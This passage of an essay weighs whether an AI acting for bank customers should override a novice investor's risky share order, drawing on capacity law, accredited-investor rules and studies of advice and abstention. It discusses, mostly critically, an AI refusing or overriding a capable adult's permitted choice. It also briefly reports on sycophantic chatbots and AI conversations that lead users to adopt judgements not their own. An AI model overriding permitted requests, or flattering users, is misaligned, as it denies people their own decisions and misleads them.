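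Den Hartogh's proposal would at least make refusals more honest. The company would have to tell the cleaner that he understands the risk but that it considers the loss too great, which he could dispute more easily than a finding that he is incompetent. However, the proposal also permits hard paternalism, so a capable adult's decision could still be overruled.

Den Hartogh challenges defenders of a fixed threshold to explain where they put it. If running one's own life is all that matters, anyone able to choose should qualify, so a higher minimum must reflect some concern for people's welfare. But a defender can admit that welfare helps to set the minimum without weighing it again in every case. A legislature sets the driving age partly by looking at accidents, but a careful twenty-year-old and a slightly less careful one then have the same right to drive. There are good reasons not to grade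 people above the minimum. One is that an assessor may be wrong about what is good for them, which den Hartogh thinks is the strongest argument for a fixed threshold, at least in law. Carter's opacity respect gives another.

### Capacity in English law

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, comes close to a threshold view. It presumes that a person has capacity unless someone shows that he lacks it. Nobody may treat him as unable to decide merely because his decision is unwise, or before they have taken all practicable steps to help him decide. He lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain makes him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at one time, so a person may be able to choose a meal but not sell a house.

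The cleaner's ignorance of shares is not an impairment, so he has capacity under this test. The Act also counts someone as able to understand if he can follow an explanation suited to his circumstances, such as one in simple language or with pictures. If an AI quizzed the cleaner in financial jargon and he failed, the result would reflect the jargon more than his ability to understand.

Courts had taken a similar approach before the Act. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests* describes the case of Ms B, who refused the treatment keeping her alive. Her carers sincerely believed that she would come to value her life again and that she didn't appreciate this. The court held that she had capacity and that her own view of her interests should prevail. A capable patient may refuse treatment, or choose among the treatments on offer, for rational reasons, irrational reasons or none,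 but she can't demand a treatment that nobody offers. The company might use this limit to defend its refusal, since nothing in the Act obliges a business to buy shares for anybody, but the company does offer the purchase to the actuary.

English judges have considered risk. In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal said that a patient needs greater capacity for a graver decision. The judge in Ms B's case warned against confusing capacity with the nature of the decision, however grave its consequences. The Act requires a person to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of his options, and a riskier decision may have more of them. But a risky decision isn't always hard to understand. The cleaner's order is very risky, since he could lose everything if the company fails, but it is quite easy to understand. A bond whose return depends on three currencies might be safer but much harder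 to follow. So if the AI tested understanding, it would sometimes have to ask more about the safer product.

### Legal capacity without a test of competence

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) says that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to exercise them, for instance by signing a contract. The article mentions their equal right to control their own financial affairs and requires states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise legal capacity.

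The committee that monitors the convention interpreted the article in *General Comment No. 1* (2014). It distinguished legal capacity from mental capacity (decision-making skills, which naturally vary between people) and held that lacking mental capacity never justifies removing someone's legal capacity. It therefore rejected laws that remove people's authority because of a diagnosis, a bad decision, or a failed test of ability. The Mental Capacity Act uses a test of ability. The committee objected that states apply such tests in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities, presume that the tests can accurately assess the inner workings of the mind, and deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

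The committee wanted to replace substitutes who decide in a person's best interests with helpers who support the person's own decision. If nobody can find out what the person wants despite real efforts, the helpers should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences. Den Hartogh doesn't oppose competence tests, but explains why taking decisions away can hurt even people who would fail one. A woman with dementia whose family no longer lets her cook or spend her own money will rightly feel that they don't respect her wishes or recognise her as an equal.

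Psychiatrists have objected strongly to the committee's position. In *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015), Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues argued that it could endanger the health, and even the lives, of people too ill to see that they need treatment. *Neuroethics and treatment without consent* criticises legal reasoning about capacity for naïvely accepting whatever will and preference a person expresses. It also doubts that courts can neatly separate one decision from another, as when they find that a person can't consent to treatment for psychosis but can marry or make a will. The article accepts such differences when one decision is more complex than the other. An AI faces a similar problem if a user in a manic episode clearly orders it to give away all his money, because that preference may last only a week.

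Some lawyers and philosophers accept Article 12 but not the committee's reading of it. The Essex Autonomy Project, a research group at the University of Essex, concluded in 2014 that the Mental Capacity Act did not fully comply with the convention, but that complying would not require Britain to abolish decisions by substitutes. Canada and Australia had already declared, when they ratified the convention, that they understood it to permit such decisions. The committee's reading also raises a practical difficulty, because whoever interprets an unconscious person's will has considerable power over him, whether the law calls the interpreter a substitute or a supporter.

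Children also pose a problem for the view that competence doesn't matter at all, since few people would let a toddler refuse an injection. An age limit may be fairer than a test because it restricts everyone for the same part of life. Glod adds that a young child hasn't had time to find out what matters to him, while an adult has. These arguments support treating adults alike, but competence still helps explain why childhood has to end at about eighteen rather than at four or forty.

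### An uninformed but capable adult

Suppose the cleaner orders the shares because he believes their price can never fall below what he paid. The AI corrects him, he understands the explanation, and he still wants to buy. The views differ on what the AI should be allowed to do.

| View | While he is mistaken | Once he understands and still wants the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sliding | Override him if it judges better than he does | Keep overriding him for as long as it judges better |
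| Fixed threshold | Hold the order and correct him | Buy |
| Buchanan and Brock | Hold the order and correct him | Buy only if he reasons well enough for so large a risk |
| Roberts | Hold the order, correct him and ask what he wants the money for | Buy if the gamble fits his plans, or if he meets a higher standard |
| *General Comment No. 1* | Offer an explanation and help in deciding | Buy |

A fixed threshold and *General Comment No. 1* give him nearly the same authority, because he is an ordinary adult who would pass any reasonable test. They differ on someone who could not follow even a patient explanation from the AI. The threshold view would let someone else decide for that person, while *General Comment No. 1* would have the AI or a human supporter work out what the person wanted and act on that.

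The cleaner might also refuse to hear the explanation because he is in a hurry or tired of warnings. Roberts asks people to exercise their capacities, so a man who won't take in the facts may not have shown enough competence for a large gamble. The test in the Mental Capacity Act is whether he is able to understand, and his impatience doesn't show that he isn't. The committee says that people may refuse support. An AI could respect his refusal and still tell him, in the sentence that asks him to confirm, that he may lose all his savings if the company fails.

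## How can novices be protected without losing authority?

If the AI corrects the cleaner's mistake and then buys the shares, he keeps his authority but may still lose all his savings. Several safeguards would make that loss less likely without requiring the AI to decide whether he is an expert. Regulators, banks and software designers have tried most of them, though seldom with an AI placing the orders.

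### The same limit for everyone

Since 1998, British supermarkets have sold paracetamol, a painkiller that can destroy the liver in overdose, in packs of no more than 16 tablets, and pharmacies have normally sold no more than 32 at a time. A liver specialist gets the same pack as anyone else. In a 2013 study in the *BMJ*, Hawton and colleagues estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales in the eleven years after the change were 43 per cent lower than expected from earlier trends. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the limits barely inconvenience most people. They are hardest on people with chronic pain, who need the tablets every week and have to keep going back for more.

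In the earlier example, a bank lets no customer put more than half their savings into one company. If the company failed, the actuary and the cleaner would each keep the other half. This limit treats them equally, but both lose some authority, and it would be hardest on a customer with a good reason to exceed it, such as months of research. General limits therefore suit options that are hardly ever worth having.

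### Warnings and delays that grow with the stakes

A delay takes less authority from the user than a cap does, because he can still do what he wants in the end. The AI could base the length of the wait on how much of the user's savings an order commits and how hard the order would be to undo. An order for £50 of shares might go through at once. An order that put all of someone's savings into publicly traded shares might wait a day, and one that put all of them into a private company, whose shares he might be unable to sell for years, might wait a week. After the wait, the AI would tell the user in a sentence what he could lose and ask him to confirm.

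Britain's financial regulator already requires something like this for cryptoassets. Anyone buying from a firm for the first time has to wait 24 hours, even if they work in finance.

A protective delay that covers only some people can deny them a choice that others keep, as an American rule of 1978 shows. Patients who want a sterilisation paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must sign a consent form at least 30 days beforehand, with a shorter wait for premature births and emergency abdominal surgery. The government introduced the rule after doctors had sterilised poor women, many of them Black, Latina or Native American, without real consent. A pause is reasonable because the operation is hard to reverse, but federal law imposes no such wait on women with private insurance. A woman on Medicaid who signs too late in her pregnancy may leave hospital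 without the operation she asked for, when a privately insured woman could have had it.

Even an equal delay harms people who have to act quickly. If the share price jumps overnight, the cleaner and the actuary both miss the gain. The bank could reduce that harm by shortening the wait for anything the user can easily sell again.

### A short test in place of a credential

American law already lets some investors take risks that others may not. Companies can raise money privately, without the disclosures required for a public sale, if they sell to "accredited investors". Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026) explains that since 1982 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, has mostly used wealth as a proxy for financial sophistication. According to Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Rule Changes And Seeks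 Comments On Additional Accredited Investor Pathways* (2026), a person generally needs an income of $200,000, or $300,000 together with a spouse, or a net worth above $1 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has asked why the rule should exclude a finance professor who earns $100,000 but include people who inherited their money.

The SEC's *Order Designating Certain Professional Licenses as Qualifying Natural Persons* (2020) added three professional licences as alternatives to the wealth tests. Candidates for two of them, Series 7 and Series 82, must already be associated with a securities firm. Anyone can take the exam for the third, Series 65, but those who pass still need a state to grant the licence. The change therefore helped people who worked in finance but did little for people in other jobs who had taught themselves to read a balance sheet.

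An examination open to everyone would help him more. U.S. Congress' *Equal Opportunity for All Investors Act of 2025* (2025) would give the SEC a year to set one up. The House of Representatives passed the same requirement in a larger bill, the INVEST Act. According to Taft's *US House of Representatives Passes Bill to Expand Definition of Accredited Investor*, the examination must be one that a financially sophisticated person is unlikely to fail. On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on an examination of its own, which FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator, would write. It also asked about accepting more credentials, including those of accountants and financial planners.

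National Law Review's *SEC Considers Expansions to the Definition of Accredited Investor* describes a proposed two-hour exam with about 75 multiple-choice questions. Anyone aged 18 or over could take it for about $100, and a pass would be valid for ten years. Someone who failed would have to wait 30 days to try again, or 180 days after three failures within two years. The plan was still pending at the end of November, when Alois (2026), in *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam*, reported that the head of the broker Robinhood was campaigning for the change.

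State regulators doubt that such an examination would protect people. Their association, NASAA (2025), wanted a test of relevant knowledge combined with practical experience. It told Congress that it opposed using the industry's existing entry-level examination, which the SEC expects to use as a model for the new one. The SEC reports no evidence that the 2020 change harmed investors, but that change admitted licensed professionals, so we can infer little from their record about members of the public who pass a two-hour test.

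A knowledge test also can't do everything the wealth tests were meant to do. The SEC's definition covers people who can bear a loss as well as people who understand the risk, and passing an exam doesn't make the cleaner better able to bear a loss. NASAA would have preferred to exclude retirement savings from the net-worth test, so that people who invested had something to fall back on. The new routes would supplement the wealth tests, as A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposal* (2026) points out, so a rich heir would never have to take the exam. Passing could also expose the cleaner to performance-based fees. Mondaq's *SEC Advances “Responsible Retailization” Through A Potential Accredited Investor Exam* explains that the law now shields most people of modest means from these fees, but a separate proposal would let advisers charge them to accredited investors.

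In the savings case the AI can use a much shorter test. Anyone in the United States may buy listed shares without an examination, and questions on corporate governance have little to do with whether the cleaner understands his own order. The AI could ask both users what would happen to their savings if the company failed, whether the price could fall below what they paid, and what they would live on if it did. If the cleaner got one wrong, the AI would explain and let him try again without a 30-day wait. This is closer to the Mental Capacity Act's approach of assessing what people can understand with help. The test would still shut out a man who understands the risk but freezes when tested, unless he can show his understanding another way, such as by talking it through.

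### Limits that lift with practice

New Zealand introduced the first full system of graduated driving licences in 1987, and many other places have copied it. A new driver starts under supervision, then may drive unsupervised but not late at night or with most passengers, and finally gets a full licence. In a study of American states published in *JAMA*, Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) found that the strictest programmes were associated with a 26 per cent lower rate of fatal crashes among drivers aged 16, but a 12 per cent higher rate among those aged 18. One possible reason is that some teenagers waited until they were 18, when many states drop the restrictions, and so began with no practice. Driving also endangers other people, which gives a state a stronger reason to restrict new drivers than a bank has to restrict savers.

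In 1984, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers, two researchers at IBM, tested a "training wheels" version of a commercial word processor that restricted beginners only for their own benefit. It blocked functions that often got new users into trouble, and anyone who chose one from a menu saw a message that it was not available. Beginners learned the basics substantially faster with this version than with the full program, and did better on a test of understanding afterwards. The menus still listed the blocked functions, so learners knew what they would be able to do later, but a beginner who needed one sooner could not use it.

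A bank's AI could stop new customers from putting more than a tenth of their savings into any one company, then remove the limit after six months and three purchases. It should count purchases rather than profits, because a novice can profit for a few months by luck. The limit should also end automatically, because if the AI decided when each customer was ready, it would still be ranking people. An actuary would start with the same limit as a cleaner, though the bank could let both skip the practice period by answering questions about their order.

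This arrangement works badly for decisions that people make only once. A woman who inherits £40,000 and wants to buy a share of her sister's café cannot practise on smaller purchases of that kind first.

### Limits people set for themselves

When a customer opens an account, the AI could instead ask whether to set a limit on future orders. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) studied a Philippine bank that offered some customers an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 28 per cent of those offered it accepted. After a year, the savings of everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a control group.

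People can also choose the wrong limit. In a later Philippine experiment by Anett John, *When Commitment Fails* (2020), savers promised to pay in regular instalments and chose their own penalty for stopping. Savings rose on average, but 55 per cent of those who signed up stopped paying and incurred the penalty. The best explanation was that they had set penalties too small to change their behaviour.

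A limit that users can lift is less risky for them. British gambling firms must let customers cap their own deposits. A customer can lower the cap immediately but must wait at least 24 hours to raise it. Suppose the cleaner had limited himself to putting a fifth of his savings in one company. If he then told the AI to invest the rest there too, it would remind him of the limit and, if he removed it, buy the shares the next day. He would have authority over both the order and the rule that delayed it. The actuary could set the same limit or none.

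People who set no limit get no protection, and they may include those who most need it. A bank could give everyone a limit by default and let them remove it, but many would keep it without thinking about it, so the bank could hardly say they had chosen it.

### Help with a decision that stays the user's

Hospitals have tested this kind of help for decades, using leaflets, videos and websites that set out patients' options and prompt them to consider what matters to them. Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials of these decision aids in 2024 for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Patients who used them knew more, judged the risks more accurately and more often chose in line with their own values. The AI could do the same for the cleaner. It would ask what the money is for, compare a chance at a house with a secure pension, show him how each plan could fail, and then carry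 out his decision.

In the earlier example of 200 competent customers and 800 novices, deferring to everyone was worth 0.54 per decision and overriding everyone was worth 0.60. If an explanation made a fraction s of the novices as reliable as the competent customers, deferring to everyone would be worth 0.54 + 0.16s. This is better than overriding everyone if s is above 0.375, so the explanation would have to work for more than three in eight novices. The threshold would be lower if we also gave value to deciding for oneself.

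Whether an AI can explain things that well depends on how its developers build it. MIT IDE's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research on people's false beliefs about money. A chatbot designed to challenge these beliefs corrected them most effectively, and the corrections lasted. An ordinary chatbot did about as well as asking people to pause and reconsider, partly because such chatbots tend to agree with users. A bank would need something better than a standard assistant to claim it had informed the cleaner.

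Novices may also be unable to tell good help from bad. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (McCreadie, 2025) reports a laboratory study with 64 participants. The AI advisers often matched human ones at finding out what people wanted, but struggled when someone's wishes conflicted. Participants trusted an adviser with an extroverted manner more and were more satisfied with it, even though its advice was worse. The bank should therefore check the advice itself rather than rely on customers' ratings.

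The time people have also matters. Li and colleagues gave some participants in a timed examination fuller, simpler answers matched to their expertise, but the non-experts did not always benefit because they had little time to read them. The paper recommends letting users adjust the answers themselves. A cleaner with ten minutes before his bus might want one sentence then, and the whole comparison on Sunday when he has more time.

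Some people would rather not decide at all. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find those that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt judgements that were not really their own or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in some of these, users asked the AI's permission for basic decisions, including financial ones, or sent personal messages exactly as it had written them. A few later regretted the messages, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm more favourably than average.

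Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as harmful in itself. If the cleaner tells the AI to choose his funds because he finds the subject dull, he is using his authority, as long as he knows what he has handed over and can take it back. He loses it when he stops noticing that he has a choice, and an AI can make that less likely by asking him about his aims before it recommends anything.

### What lay people want from an adviser

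Overriding novices is supposed to help lay people, but they don't seem to want it. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov compared four designs for an adviser in two scenarios, one about health and one about finance. Two of the designs gave priority to good outcomes, and the other two left the decision with the user. Of the latter, "complete agency" offered only information, while "guided agency" added a recommendation. Participants consistently rejected the designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred complete agency from an AI and guided agency from a human expert.

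People may choose differently when the decision is real. *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* quotes the study's observation that many people keep using AI agents that decide for them. The study's participants were also choosing a design in general, and someone who wants only the facts from an AI may change his mind when he sees twelve funds and doesn't understand how they differ. An AI could suit both preferences by giving the cleaner the facts first and a recommendation if he asks for one.

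### When the AI gives no advice

An AI that stays silent leaves the decision with the user. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that this silence affects people differently depending on how expert they feel. In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, debts and pensions. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change the choice. The AI advised one group every time. For the other group, it twice showed only the words "No advice available". The instructions had told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but the researchers picked the silences at random.

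Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and Wolczynski and colleagues recorded how often people switched to the option it recommended:

| Participants | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes stayed silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those who rated their financial skill highest (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the fall among the less confident was not significant by itself. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own opinions, and that silence gives them a rest. Similarly, hospital clinicians who get too many alerts begin to ignore them.

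Switching to the AI's recommendation did not always improve a person's choice. Every decision had two good options, and the AI recommended the second to anyone who had already chosen the first. Exploratory results suggest that silence helped the confident group accept advice when it would have improved their choice. But these people felt expert, which doesn't mean they were, so the study can't show how silence would affect the actuary.

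The paper concludes that designers must adjust how often an AI abstains to suit the people it serves. If the AI did this by guessing who was an expert, all the problems of proxies would return, though less would be at stake because no one would lose the right to decide. Letting each user choose between advice every time and advice on request would be simpler. The cleaner would also need to know what the AI's silence means, because if he orders the shares and it says nothing, he may think it found no problem.

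### A reason and a right of appeal

If an AI overrides someone, it can at least say why and give that person a way to challenge it. American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. If the AI tells the cleaner that "the order puts all your savings into one company", he can reply, for instance, that he has a pension elsewhere, but "this product is not suitable for you" gives him nothing specific to answer.

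Few people appeal, even when they would probably win. Many older Americans get their public health insurance through private companies, which can require approval before a treatment. According to the health policy research organisation KFF, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7 per cent of these companies' refusals in 2023, and the companies fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those appealed. People may be more likely to appeal the strongest cases, so we can't assume that most of the other refusals were wrong too. But many people who would have won probably never tried, perhaps because they were ill or didn't know they could appeal.

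The cleaner needs a quick appeal. A bank could promise that staff would review each refusal within a day, and that the AI would otherwise place the order. The bank would then bear the consequences of any delay. It could also publish how often its reviewers reversed refusals for different groups of customers. If second-language writers won appeals far more often than native speakers, the bank would have evidence that its AI was misjudging them.

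An appeal does not make the original rule fair, because if the AI refuses the cleaner and obeys the actuary, the cleaner has to argue for something the actuary gets by asking.

### A rule that sorts by profession

American rules on medical software distinguish between users by profession. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that recommends diagnoses or treatments is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must be for health professionals and must let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. Software that makes the same recommendations to patients or their carers does not qualify.

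In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to relax the conditions for professionals' software, for example by tolerating some tools that give a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list, but patients' software stayed outside the exemption. A 2019 draft would have treated patients more like doctors. The FDA proposed not to enforce the device rules against software for patients with non-serious conditions, as long as they could review the basis for its advice themselves. The FDA dropped this proposal from the final guidance in 2022.

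There is a case for the distinction, because a doctor has training and colleagues and could lose her licence, so she is more likely to catch the software's mistakes. The rule also binds software makers and takes no treatment decision away from a patient. But a company may find it cheaper to sell only to professionals than to meet the device rules, and then even the most experienced patient can't use its tool. The condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation is the more useful part of the law, because a designer could apply it to everyone by showing the evidence in words the user can follow.

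If a bank copied the rule, its AI would buy the shares for anyone with a financial qualification and refuse everybody else. This check would be quick and cheap to run, but it would also approve the order the actuary placed on the evening she had been drinking.

### The savings order under each arrangement

The table assumes that both users order the AI to put everything into one company's listed shares and still want to after hearing the risk.

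| Arrangement | The cleaner | The actuary | Who still loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same limit for everyone | Gets half of what he ordered | The same | Anyone with a good reason to exceed the limit |
| Delay that grows with the stakes | Gets the shares after a day | The same | Anyone who had to act at once |
| Short test on the order | Gets the shares when he has answered correctly | The same | People who understand but do badly in tests |
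| Limit that lifts with practice | Gets a tenth now and the rest after six months | The same | People with one large decision to make |
| Limit set by the user | Gets the shares, a day later if he first has to lift his limit | The same | People who set no limit, or the wrong one |
| Help in deciding | Gets the shares | The same | People who can't tell good help from bad |
| Reason and appeal after a refusal | Gets the shares if he appeals and wins | Gets them at once if the rule exempts experts | People who don't appeal |
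| Sorting by profession | Gets nothing | Gets the shares at once | Competent people without the qualification, and professionals who make a mistake |

Most of the equal arrangements let an informed gambler go ahead. Only the general limit stops him permanently, and it stops the actuary too.

The bank could combine several of these, for instance by using the one-day wait to explain the risk and ask the three questions. But each addition takes more of the user's time. If the cleaner had to go through a wait, a test, a comparison of his options and six months of practice, he might give up without the bank ever recording a refusal.
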